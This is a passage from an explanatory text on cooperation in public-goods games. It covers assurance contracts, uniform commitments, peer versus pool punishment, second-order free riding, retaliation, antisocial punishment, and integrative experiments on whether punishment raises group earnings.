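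Reischmann and Oechssler showed that groups whose members keep adjusting their offers towards higher earnings should settle on an efficient outcome. In their experiment, people contributed more under this procedure than in the ordinary game. But "efficient" here means only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose four players answer "four" and the fifth refuses. The four earn 24 tokens each, and any who insisted on "five" would earn only 20. The free rider earns 44 and has no reason to join. The contributors could all insist on "five" for a round or two to change the free rider's mind, but each would lose money during those rounds.

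### One commitment for everyone

Setting a separate condition for each participant can make negotiations between countries very complicated. Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) studied a simpler rule, in which all participants negotiate a single common commitment, such as a minimum price for carbon emissions. Suppose each player in the running example proposes a contribution between 0 and 20 tokens, and the lowest proposal binds everyone. Promising one more token on your own costs you 0.7. Raising the common amount by one token costs you 1 and returns 1.5, so if your proposal is the lowest, you gain by raising it. Proposing the full 20 is never worse than proposing less.

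In one experiment, participation was voluntary and participants differed in what they gained and lost from cooperation. A uniform commitment led to more cooperation than individual pledges, which resemble those in the Paris climate agreement. It also led to more cooperation than common commitments tailored to each participant, as negotiators attempted in the Kyoto Protocol.

The lowest proposal can be zero if someone gains little from the good. A player who got back only 0.15 for each token in the pool would receive 0.75 for every token added to the common amount, and would therefore propose zero. The other four could contribute without this player and earn 24 tokens each. But if they are willing to do that, a player with the ordinary return can also stay out and earn 44, so voluntary participation allows one free rider, just as a contract that needs only four signatures does.

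All these procedures need someone to hold the money or make people keep their commitments, and a follower of Hobbes would say that this has to be a ruler who can use force. Supporters of assurance contracts can answer that the administrator has far less power than a ruler. It can't fine or tax anyone who hasn't signed, it doesn't have to judge who behaved badly, and it can leave most of its job to an escrow account. That is a good answer for people who have working courts and can pay in advance. It doesn't show that a group could manage without courts, and escrow can't secure work promised for later, such as patrolling a forest next winter.

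No court can force countries to contribute, so Schmidt and Ockenfels also tested agreements that participants could break. The uniform commitment still did better than the alternatives, but it also gained the most from enforcement. Its defenders can reply that the nearly 200 countries may follow Taylor's rule and lower their own contributions when another country breaks its commitment.

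## Who pays for enforcement

Enforcing an agreement takes resources, whether it is done by a ruler, the members themselves or an administrator who holds their deposits. The threat of punishment benefits everyone in the group, including members who contribute nothing to it. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and each member does best by letting the others provide it. Supporters of a central authority conclude that a group has to compel its members to contribute to enforcement. Their opponents think the resources required are often too small to matter, or that members can avoid spending them.

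### Free riding on punishment

Henrich and Boyd note that second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, earn more than punishers. If each token spent on punishment destroys three of the free rider's tokens, three of the four contributors in the running example can cancel the free rider's gain for about 1.6 tokens each. Those three end the round with 22.4 tokens each, while the fourth contributor has 24. If the free rider contributes from then on, the fourth contributor gains as much from it as the three who paid.

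One remedy is to punish second-order free riders too. The three punishers can cancel the fourth player's saving of 1.6 tokens by spending about 0.17 each. But one of the three may leave this second punishment to the other two, which saves 0.17 tokens and makes that player a third-order free rider. The other two can cancel that saving by spending 0.03 tokens each, if both take part.

The amounts shrink quickly, but a purely selfish player will avoid even the smallest. If nobody carries out the last punishment in the chain, nobody has a selfish reason to carry out the one before it, and so on back to the first. The players also have to track who failed to punish whom, which gets harder at every level.

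### Paying afterwards or in advance

Peer punishers pay only when someone free rides. If all five players contribute, punishers and non-punishers each earn 30 tokens, and nobody can tell them apart. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2011) that the number of non-punishers can then grow by chance, until a free rider arrives and goes unpunished.

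Pool punishers pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, much as taxpayers support a police force. Suppose the fund costs each of the five players 2 tokens a round. If everyone contributes and pays, each earns 28 tokens, but a player who contributes without paying earns 30. Non-payers have this advantage even in rounds when nobody free rides, so they should spread much faster than players who don't punish their peers.

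The enforcement fund's accounts show who hasn't paid into it, even when everyone contributes to the shared good. A fine of more than 2 tokens is then enough to make paying worthwhile. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) explains why the regress can stop here. The same institution fines both free riders and non-payers, so a member cannot fund one kind of fine without funding the other, and there are no third-order free riders.

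### A model in which people can stay out

Sigmund and colleagues worked out which kind of punishment would win if people simply copied whoever earned more. In their model, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. A contribution costs 1 unit, triples in value and goes entirely to the other participants. Each player follows one of five strategies:

- Contributors give 1 unit and never punish.
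- Free riders take part but give nothing.
- Abstainers stay out and earn 1 unit, whatever the others do.
- Peer punishers contribute, then pay 0.7 to fine each free rider 0.7.
- Pool punishers contribute and pay 0.7 into a fund in advance. The fund fines each free rider 0.7 for every player who paid.

Everyone earns 2 units if all contribute, 1.3 if all also pay into the fund, and nothing if all free ride. Without punishers, the population cycles. Free riders displace contributors, then abstainers displace free riders, who have nobody left to exploit. Once nearly everyone abstains, two contributors who happen to meet earn 2 units each, others copy them, and the cycle repeats.

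Punishers can also begin to spread at this point. Two pool punishers who meet among abstainers earn 1.3 units each, whereas a lone punisher among free riders loses money. If nobody can abstain, the population ends up as free riders, whichever kind of punishment is available.

The table gives the share of time that punishers dominate in the long run, if players always copy higher earners and only rarely try a strategy at random.

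| Punishment available | Only free riders face fines | Contributors who don't punish face fines too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Pool punishers 14% | Pool punishers 100% |
| Peer | Peer punishers 94% | Peer punishers 94% |
| Both | Peer punishers 95%, pool punishers 0.3% | Pool punishers 100% |

If only free riders face fines, contributors who don't pay into the punishment fund earn 2 units, while those who do earn 1.3. The payers disappear, free riders return, and the cycle repeats. If contributors who don't pay face fines too, a player who skips the 0.7-unit fee in a group with four payers loses 2.8 units in fines.

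Extra fines on non-punishers make no difference among peer punishers, because non-punishers go unnoticed as long as everyone contributes. A single non-punisher in a population of peer punishers has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over by luck, so peer punishment lasts a long time but not forever.

The fund is stable, but pool punishers earn 1.3 units each, 35 percent less than peer punishers earn when everyone contributes. The model may overstate how well peer punishment works, however, because it leaves out people who punish contributors. It also does not cover how members set up the fund or who makes sure that it fines the right people.

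### Tests with real money

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested these predictions on 20 groups of five. In each round, players could stay out and earn 40 cents, or take part and decide whether to contribute 50 cents. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among the participants. Players could pay 50 cents to fine one offender 1 euro, or pay 50 cents in advance towards a "police" that fined every offender 1 euro for each player who had paid. Some groups had only one of these options.

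After two practice games, the groups played ten rounds in which only free riders could be fined, then 15 in which contributors who didn't punish could be fined too. Eight groups could use both the police and peer punishment. In these groups, a majority of players paid for the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment never had a majority. In six groups that had only the police, a majority paid in 83 percent of the last ten rounds, though with so few groups this was not significantly more than half.

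In those six groups, the fines on non-payers raised contributions but reduced average earnings by about a third. With the police fully established, players earned about 51 cents a round. They would have earned 1.05 euros if everyone had contributed without paying for punishment, and 40 cents by staying out.

Despite the paper's title, these results are weak evidence of what people prefer. Once one player had paid for the police, any other participant who didn't pay saved 50 cents and lost 1 euro. With four payers, the fine was 4 euros. A single determined payer could therefore make paying the best choice for every other participant. However, players who had both options used the police slightly more than peer punishment even before non-payers faced fines, which suggests a preference but contradicts the model.

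In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. In each round, every student chose to play without punishment, with peer punishment or with a punishment fund, or to stay out. Those who played did so only with members of their group who had made the same choice. Contributing cost 1 unit, which was tripled and went to the other players, and paying into the fund cost another 0.5. In nine groups the fund fined only free riders, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who hadn't paid into it.

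| | Fund fined only free riders | Fund also fined non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Choices within the fund's game to pay for it | 5% | 99% |
| Choices to contribute, across all games | 49% | 88% |

Most students in both sets of groups started with peer punishment. Where the fund also fined non-payers, 63 percent were choosing it by the last round. They could leave it at any time, so this is much better evidence than the police experiment that people will accept compulsory payment. Students in those groups also earned almost as much with the fund as with peer punishment, averaging 4.46 units a round compared with 4.49, including the 3 units that everyone received at the start of each round. In theory peer punishment should have earned them half a unit more, but free riding and fines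 used up nearly all of the difference.

Voluntary funds sometimes work. Players paid into Yamagishi's fund, and groups usually hired Andreoni and Gee's hired gun, even though players weren't fined for not paying for enforcement. But the hired gun was very cheap, and because its fund had a minimum, one player's payment could decide whether the group got it. In the Vienna fund, each payment added a little to the fines and cost the payer 0.5 units however many others paid.

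### Voting to make everyone pay

The loss of a third in the police experiment was largely due to its deliberately expensive design. Five payers together spent 2.50 euros a round even if nobody free rode. Hilbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with a cheaper authority, whose main cost was fixed and shared among the taxpayers. If it fined tax evaders as well as free riders, each taxpayer owed 5 cents plus an equal share of 50 cents, or 15 cents in total when all five paid. Full cooperation would then earn each player 90 cents.

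The 125 participants, biology students in Kiel, played in groups of five and first tried both versions of the authority. When the authority fined only free riders, one taxpayer was enough to establish it, and each player hoped someone else would pay. About 61 percent of players contributed to the shared good, and average earnings were 63 cents a round. When the authority also fined tax evaders, 97 percent contributed and average earnings rose to 86 cents.

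The students then chose between the two versions for the last 15 rounds. In ten groups, each player chose again every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. At first, eight of these groups had a majority against fining tax evaders, although all ten had earned more with the fines. The other 15 groups held a single secret vote that bound everyone for all 15 rounds, and 12 of them voted to fine tax evaders. Groups that voted earned 86 cents a round, compared with 64 cents for groups whose players chose individually.

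Questionnaires suggest that those who chose individually hoped everyone would play fair, so that nobody would have to pay for an authority. Only one of the 25 groups chose the milder authority and then kept contributing for all 15 rounds without paying taxes.

The vote let players bind each other, much as in Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". But it also committed them for 15 rounds, which may have made them think further ahead. An experiment in which each player chose once, only for themselves, for all 15 rounds could separate these two explanations.

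### How much second-order free riding matters

Defenders of peer punishment accept that punishers earn less but doubt that this stops it from working. The Vienna experiment gives them some support. In the groups whose fund also fined non-payers, only 9 percent of choices in the peer-punishment game were to punish, yet these few punishers kept free riding down to 16 percent. Punishers averaged 3.78 units, compared with 4.77 for contributors who did not punish. Part of that gap probably arose because people punish only when there are free riders, and contributors earn less in those rounds anyway.

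Punishers lose little when free riding is rare, as in the model by Boyd and colleagues, but they always lose something because people sometimes fail to contribute by mistake. In an evolutionary model, even a small disadvantage lets non-punishers slowly take over unless competition between groups offsets it. Among people, a little extra respect for those who do their share of punishing could easily offset the disadvantage.

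Experimenters have generally found that people don't punish non-punishers. In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) looked for such punishment among the Turkana, a herding people of about a million in Kenya who have no central authority to organize their raids. Each raider runs about a 1 percent risk of death, and men may beat or fine cowards and deserters in their own age group. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees someone behave like a coward. They disapproved much more of the warrior if he did nothing than if he punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man.

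Most Turkana participants thought that punishers should consult others and belong to the group responsible for the offender, so the Turkana regulate punishment without handing it to a ruler. But these were judgments about imaginary people, and Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly punishing a non-punisher. Disapproval may be enough to get people to help punish a coward, because doing so is much less dangerous than going on a raid.

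Second-order free riding can even help contributors when the punishers are free riders. Szolnok and Perc, in *Second-order free-riding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, describe a model in which some free riders punish contributors and others don't. The free riders who don't punish can form a layer around the contributors who punish free riders, protecting these contributors from the free riders who would punish them.

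### Refusing help costs nothing

Advocates of reciprocity have a different answer, because people save money when they refuse to help free riders, as Milinski and colleagues pointed out. Panchanathan and Boyd's 2004 paper, *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, models a group that plays one public-goods round and then a series of helping rounds. In each helping round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can provide a benefit *b* at a cost *c*. "Shunners" contribute to the public good and help only members in good standing. Members who don't contribute lose good standing permanently, but those who refuse to help a deserving member can regain it by helping later.

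Let *C* be the net cost of contributing and *w* the probability of another helping round. If nobody makes mistakes, a few free riders cannot spread among shunners when

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\times\frac{b-c}{1-w} > C$$

The left-hand side is what a member in good standing can expect to gain from the helping rounds. In the running example, *C* is 14 tokens. If help costs 2 tokens and is worth 6, each member gains an average of 3.2 tokens a round, so five helping rounds are enough to make free riding unprofitable.

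Mistakes strengthen shunning, although they undermine punishment that the punisher has to pay for. When someone loses good standing by accident, shunners save the cost of helping that person, while cooperators who help everyone still pay it. Shunners therefore earn more than these cooperators. This reverses the usual second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators who refuse to punish earn more than those who do.

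The condition doesn't depend on how much the public good benefits the group, so the threat of exclusion can sustain a useless or harmful custom just as well as an irrigation system. Shunning is also hard to start in a group whose members already help each other regardless of who contributes to the public good. A newcomer who refuses to help non-contributors looks selfish to everyone else and loses their help.

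Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model omits people who contribute to the public good but never help anyone. In his simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. Under the original rules, they would lose their good standing the first time they refused to help a deserving member. His objection is therefore probably most serious for groups that keep track of who contributed but not of who helped. The students in Milinski's experiment could see a record of who had helped on their screens, and in the model everyone knows everyone else's history.

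### Leaving it to the member with the lowest cost

Sometimes one punisher is enough, and even a selfish person would rather punish than let the offender get away with it. The difficulty is that everyone hopes someone else will act, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose punishing costs *K* and stopping the offender is worth *U* to each of *n* potential punishers. If they all think alike and can't talk, each should punish with probability

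$$p = 1-\left(\frac{K}{U}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

In the running example, *K* is 4.7 tokens for a contributor who punishes alone, and *U* is 6 tokens for each round the offender contributes after being punished. If the offender contributes for one round, each of the four contributors punishes with a probability of 8 percent, and the chance that at least one of them does is 28 percent. If the offender contributes for two rounds, that chance rises to 72 percent.

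In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) tested how the number of victims affects enforcement, using 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal 50 units from each of two or five victims, and any victim could pay 25 to recover everybody's money. Theory predicts that at least one victim will act 75 percent of the time in groups of two, but only 58 percent of the time in groups of five. As predicted, individual victims were less willing to act in the larger groups.

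In other groups, acting cost one victim 25 units and the others 35. Without discussing it, players learned to leave it to the person with the lower cost. At first these low-cost players acted less often in larger groups, but over time they became equally reliable in both group sizes. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) had already concluded that costly punishment doesn't require a taste for punishing, and that central enforcement can grow out of arbitrary differences between people.

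If one member gains enough from punishing free riders to do it voluntarily, the group can enforce contributions without taxes or a vote. But this moves the group towards a hierarchy, with that member doing most of the punishing. There may be no volunteer if stopping a free rider takes several people, or would leave any one person who did it worse off.

### Paying the punishers

A group could also combine the two approaches by having an authority reward members who punish. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models this with the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Some cooperators punish free riders, some reward their partners, and plain cooperators do neither. In a large population that mixes at random, punishers earn less than plain cooperators, and the difference is the cost of punishing times the share of free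 riders. If punishing costs 0.6 units and a tenth of the population free rides, punishers need a subsidy of more than 0.06 units per game to earn more than plain cooperators. If plain cooperators received the same subsidy, punishers would still earn 0.06 units less.

Simulations of 10,000 players on a grid showed a similar pattern. Rewarding punishers raised cooperation if their punishment was strong enough, while rewarding plain cooperators had little effect. An institution that fined punishers, as a state might fine vigilantes, reduced cooperation almost to zero, below the level without any institution. Free riders survived under every policy, and when punishment cost 0.6 units and destroyed only 1 unit, they took over regardless of the institution's policy.

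The model identifies where an authority's money would do the most good, but it doesn't include a way to raise that money. The institution is outside the game, so it always acts, and players who don't support it can't outcompete it. Nguyen and colleagues subtract its spending when they calculate social welfare, but no player has to decide whether to pay. A real group would have to raise the money, probably through a compulsory fund like the one in Kiel.

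The evidence favors compulsory payment when enforcement has a standing cost, such as the wages of inspectors who must be on duty even when everyone obeys. The experiments in Vienna and Kiel support this and suggest that people will accept compulsory payment, particularly if they can vote on it. The case for compulsion is much weaker in small groups whose members can see what the others do. In these groups, a few people willing to punish free riders, or neighbors who stop lending them tools, may be enough to sustain the shared good, even if most contributors never punish anyone.

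## Whether punishment gains more than it destroys

Even if a few willing punishers can keep contributions high, the group is better off only if the extra contributions are worth more than the tokens that punishment destroys. Early work often treated higher contributions as success. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), warn that an incentive can raise cooperation and still be a very inefficient solution.

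In the running example, the group gains 0.5 tokens for every extra token contributed to the pool. Every token spent on punishment makes the group 4 tokens poorer, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. Each token spent on punishment must therefore raise contributions by 8 tokens for the group to break even.

Suppose four contributors spend a total of 4.7 tokens to cancel a free rider's gain of 14. The group loses 18.7 tokens, then gains 10 in each round that the free rider contributes everything. After two such rounds, the gains exceed the loss, provided that nobody has to punish again.

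### Winners who don't punish

*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) tested whether punishment pays in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. The 104 participants were students from the Boston area. After each round, a pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another, and pairings lasted a little over three rounds on average. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 or 3, or defect, taking 1 unit from the partner. Some students could also pay 1 unit to destroy 4 of the partner's.

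| Value of cooperation to the partner | Could players punish? | Choices to cooperate | Choices to punish | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The earnings in the last column follow from the players' choices. Cooperating creates 1 or 2 units, depending on the game, defecting only moves money from one player to the other, and punishing destroys 5 units. In the game with the smaller benefit, players punished only about once in 13 decisions, but the punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation created. Neither difference in earnings was statistically significant.

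The players who punished most tended to earn least. The five highest earners in the game with the smaller benefit never punished. Successful players usually responded to a defection by defecting, which costs nothing.

*When Punishment Pays* argues that this result doesn't carry over to groups, because while two players can sustain cooperation by answering defection with defection, a player in a larger group who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. Punishment can instead target only the free rider. Dreber and colleagues also didn't let players cooperate and punish in the same round, whereas players in a public-goods game usually punish after contributing.

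The objection seems right about groups. It also fits a later two-player experiment in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), which gave some players more power to punish than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit.

Experiments with larger groups also provide evidence against punishment. Dreber and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, most of them with public goods, and found that punishment had usually lowered average earnings or left them about the same. It had raised them in only one experiment. They accepted that the results might be different in longer games.

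### Retaliation

In most of these experiments, players couldn't immediately punish whoever had punished them. In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which they could. About a quarter of punishments led to retaliation, and contributors became less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

Suppose one contributor in the running example spends 4.7 tokens to cancel a free rider's gain, and the free rider spends 4.7 tokens in return. The contributor ends the round with about 5 tokens instead of 24, and the free rider with about 25 instead of 44. Together they lose 37 tokens, so the free rider would have to contribute for almost four rounds before the group made up the loss. A contributor who expects retaliation has good reason not to punish the free rider.

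Retaliation seems to come from the same kind of anger as the original punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, analyzed participants' written discussions and found that people mainly punished because low contributions upset them, and retaliated because the punishment upset them. As Fehr and Gächter argued, anger makes the threat to punish free riders believable, but it also lends credibility to free riders' threat to retaliate.

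### Punishing contributors

Some players also punish people who have done nothing wrong. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public-goods experiment with comparable groups in 16 cities. People punished only low contributors in some cities, but in others they punished high contributors just as much.

Balliet and colleagues list the effect on contributions in each place, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much contributions vary. An effect of 0 means no change, and 0.8 or more usually counts as large. The table shows eight of the cities.

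| City | Effect of punishment on contributions |
|---|---|
| Melbourne | 2.14 |
| Seoul | 1.64 |
| Boston | 1.36 |
| Chengdu | 1.23 |
| Minsk | 0.55 |
| Istanbul | 0.33 |
| Muscat | –0.01 |
| Athens | –0.16 |

In Muscat and Athens, players paid to punish each other and got no extra contributions in return, so punishment could only make them poorer. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law is weak and people are more tolerant of tax cheating or fare dodging.

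Antisocial punishment wastes money and also weakens deterrence, because a selfish player compares the fine for free riding with the fine for contributing. If free riders in the running example lose 18 tokens to punishment and contributors lose 6, free riding costs only 12 tokens more in fines, which is less than the 14 tokens it gains. The 18-token fine would have been enough to deter free riding if contributors had not been fined too.

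It is not obvious why anyone would punish high contributors, since, as *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* points out, the punishers benefit from the generosity they punish. The usual explanation is revenge, since low contributors may suspect that high contributors punished them in an earlier round. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) used the data from the 16 cities and a new Israeli experiment to question whether this holds in general. Revenge can't be the whole explanation, because Gächter and Herrmann also found antisocial punishment in Russian and Swiss games that people played only once, where there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

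Punishment can also enforce harmful contributions. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which contributing made both the contributor and the group poorer, yet players contributed more when they could punish each other. Many participants thought it inappropriate to contribute nothing, even in this game. If the multiplier in the running example were 0.8, full contribution would turn 100 tokens into 80, and a group that punished people for keeping their money would lose even more. Higher contributions are therefore a poor measure of success unless contributing benefits the group.

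### Whether time pays back the cost

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton published the strongest reply to these findings in 2008. They pointed out that most experiments last about ten rounds, so players may pay for punishment but finish before they benefit from it. They had groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. In the 50-round games, groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not.

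Suppose the five players in the running example would contribute half their tokens each round without punishment. With punishment, they still contribute half for the first five rounds, and together they spend 10 tokens a round on fines that destroy another 30. From the sixth round on, everyone contributes everything and nobody needs to punish. After five rounds, the group is 200 tokens behind where it would have been without punishment, but it then gains 25 a round. It is still 75 behind after ten rounds, breaks even in round 13 and is 925 ahead after 50.

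This calculation slightly understates the benefit of punishment, because contributions usually fall when nobody can punish. But it also assumes that players stop retaliating and stop punishing contributors. If they don't, they lose more the longer they play. A long game therefore helps only groups that eventually agree on what everyone should contribute.

Averages across many experiments provide more evidence about contributions than about earnings. In the 2011 review by Balliet and colleagues, punishment raised cooperation by an average of 0.70 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 in games played once and 0.92 in repeated games with fixed groups. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51, which was not significantly less than the effect of punishment.

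Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, then analyzed 83 results from experiments in 18 countries, all using Fehr and Gächter's method. Punishment's average effect on contributions was 0.77. It worked better in games with more rounds, and in countries where more people say that most others can be trusted, even though such countries might seem to need punishment less. Balliet and Van Lange suggest that trusting societies have stronger norms in favor of both contributing and punishing free riders, so people who get punished are more likely to feel guilty than angry.

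The result about trust is weaker than the number of countries suggests. Twelve of the 18 countries contributed only one result, and ten of those results came from Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation between results.

The two reviews also disagree about how unpublished studies distort the average. Both used the same statistical method to estimate the missing results. The 2011 review concluded that large effects were missing and raised its estimate from 0.70 to 0.81, while the 2013 review concluded that small ones were missing and lowered its estimate from 0.77 to 0.57. Under both adjusted estimates, punishment raises contributions on average, but neither review measured whether it raises earnings.

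### One experiment with 360 versions

Researchers have written more than 2,500 papers about punishment in public-goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most experiments change one or two features of the game and keep the rest fixed. If two experiments get different results, it is hard to tell which of the many differences between them is responsible.

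Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, dealt with this problem by varying 14 features at once. Groups had 2 to 20 players, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and the MPCR ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Some players could chat, reward each other or see what the others earned. Some had to contribute all or nothing. Each version of the game ran with and without punishment, with everything else unchanged. 7,100 people played under 360 sets of conditions. The final version, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, appeared in *Science* in April 2026 with the same main figures.

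The experiment had two waves. The first spread 320 conditions evenly across the possible combinations and aimed to run each once, which made any single result unreliable. The second took 20 new combinations at random and ran each 8 to 12 times with punishment and 8 to 12 times without. Alsobay and colleagues could therefore look for patterns in the first wave and check them on new games in the second.

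### Comparing games with different stakes

Groups in a game with a high multiplier earn more than groups in a game with a low one, even if they cooperate equally well. To compare them, Alsobay and colleagues used a measure called normalized efficiency:

$$\text{normalized efficiency} = \frac{E - E_0}{E_1 - E_0}$$

Here *E* is what the group earned, *E*₀ is what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and *E*₁ is what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything, both without punishments or rewards. In the running example, *E*₀ is 100 tokens a round and *E*₁ is 150, so a group that earns 125 scores 0.5. Ordinary efficiency, which is *E* divided by *E*₁, would be 0.83 for that group and 0.67 even for a group in which nobody contributed.

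Normalized efficiency is negative if players punish each other and contribute nothing. It can exceed 1 if rewards create extra money. In one game, 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their coins on rewarding each other every round. Their efficiency was 27, and Alsobay and colleagues left the game out of the analysis.

### Higher contributions, lower earnings

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
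|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Average contribution, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions and lowered average earnings in both waves, although the drop in earnings in the second wave was small enough that it could just about be due to chance.

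If punishment were free and nobody could give rewards, a group's normalized efficiency would equal the share of its tokens that it contributed. Groups that contributed 80 percent would then score about 0.80, but those in the first wave scored 0.63. Punishment therefore used up roughly 17 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation, while the extra contributions added about 7 percent.

These groups had less to gain from punishment than most. They contributed 73 percent of their tokens without it, whereas Fehr and Gächter's partners contributed about 38 percent. In the running example, a group that contributes 73 percent can gain at most another 13.5 tokens a round, enough to offset only about 3.4 tokens' worth of punishment. A group that contributes 38 percent can gain up to 31 tokens. The average loss therefore doesn't show that punishment would leave groups worse off when cooperation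 has already collapsed.

### From a large gain to a large loss

The effect of punishment varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. Alsobay and colleagues sorted the first wave into 20 clusters of similar games. In the best cluster, punishment raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43 percent. In one of the worst, it lowered efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44 percent. In the second wave, which gave more reliable estimates, the effect ranged from a gain of 29 percent to a loss of 44 percent.

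The true range is probably narrower, because the most extreme of 20 uncertain estimates are likely to be partly luck. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between games account for only about a third of the variation. The rest is noise that would appear even if punishment worked equally well in every game. Punishment also raised efficiency less often than the headline figures suggest, in only 5 of the 20 clusters in the first wave.

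### Predicting the results

If the differences are real, they should be predictable. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave, then used it to predict efficiency with punishment in each second-wave game from the game's rules and the group's efficiency without punishment. They gave the same task to 53 academics, mostly social scientists from an online forecasting platform, and 500 members of the public.

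The model's typical error was 4.5 percentage points, smaller than that of any of the 553 people. The academics' average prediction was off by 6.5 points and the public's by 6.4, only slightly better than predicting the first wave's average every time, which would have been off by 6.6.

This result is only limited evidence against the experts. Only six of the academics had been recruited because they had written papers on public-goods games, the researchers didn't pay the academics for accuracy, and the academics typically spent less than half a minute on a prediction. One member of the public nearly matched the model's score. But the academics did no better than the public, which suggests that knowing which features matter doesn't tell people how the features combine.

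### What makes punishment worthwhile

To find out which features the model relied on, Alsobay and colleagues took one feature at a time and shuffled its values among the games in the second wave, so that the model was given wrong values for it. The less accurate the predictions became, the more important the feature was.

| Feature | Increase in error when shuffled | When punishment did better |
|---|---|---|
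| Chat | 60% | When players could chat |
| Tokens start in the pool | 18% | When players could withdraw any amount, but not when they had to withdraw all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | In longer games, but only with chat |
| Rewards | 4.6% | When players could also reward each other |
| Damage per coin spent | About 0 | No clear pattern |

Chat was more than three times as important as any other feature. The experiment did not test why chat helped, but Alsobay and colleagues suggest that it lets players agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserves punishment, so that they don't all punish the same free rider or retaliate over a misunderstanding. That fits Ostrom's experiments, in which fines worked much better after players had talked.

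Chat may also look more important than it is. The model's measure of how cooperative a game was, efficiency without punishment, usually came from a single group in the first wave. Chat generally makes people more cooperative, so some of its apparent importance may come from compensating for that unreliable measure. Still, chat also ranked first in all four other statistical models that Alsobay and colleagues tried.

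The result for longer games is harder to reconcile with Gächter, Renner and Sefton, whose players had no chat and still gained from punishment over 50 rounds. Alsobay and colleagues stopped at 30 rounds, which may explain the difference. Groups that can't talk may need longer to agree on a standard, and many of the games probably ended before later gains made up for the early losses. Longer games also helped less when players could see each other's earnings, perhaps because players noticed that free riders and people who never punished were doing well.

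### Why stronger punishment hardly matters

The most surprising result is that the damage a player could do for each coin spent made almost no difference to the predictions, although it ranged from 1 coin to 4 in the experiment. Balliet and colleagues had found something similar for contributions in 2011. The effect was 0.87 standard deviations when spending one unit of money destroyed one unit, and 0.90 when it destroyed four.

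This may be partly because cheaper punishment saves the punishers money but leaves the target's loss unchanged. In the running example, canceling a free rider's gain always destroys 14 of the free rider's tokens. The punishers spend another 14 if each token they spend destroys one of the free rider's, 4.7 if it destroys three, and 3.5 if it destroys four. The total loss falls from 28 tokens to 18.7 and then to 17.5, so most of the saving comes from the increase from one token destroyed to three.

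That doesn't explain why even the difference between one and four seemed not to matter. In an experiment by Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann that changed only the strength of punishment, stronger punishment raised contributions. Alsobay and colleagues say that strength may matter much less than the setting, or that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave that hid the effect of strength. Their result is a reason to doubt that harsher fines can rescue a bad system of peer punishment, but it doesn't show that strength never matters.

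### Other people and other kinds of punishment

All the participants came from two online platforms, and the large majority were English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They played with strangers they would probably never meet, and had at most 45 seconds for each stage of a round. Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's account that such games are very different from real settings like vaccination or recycling.

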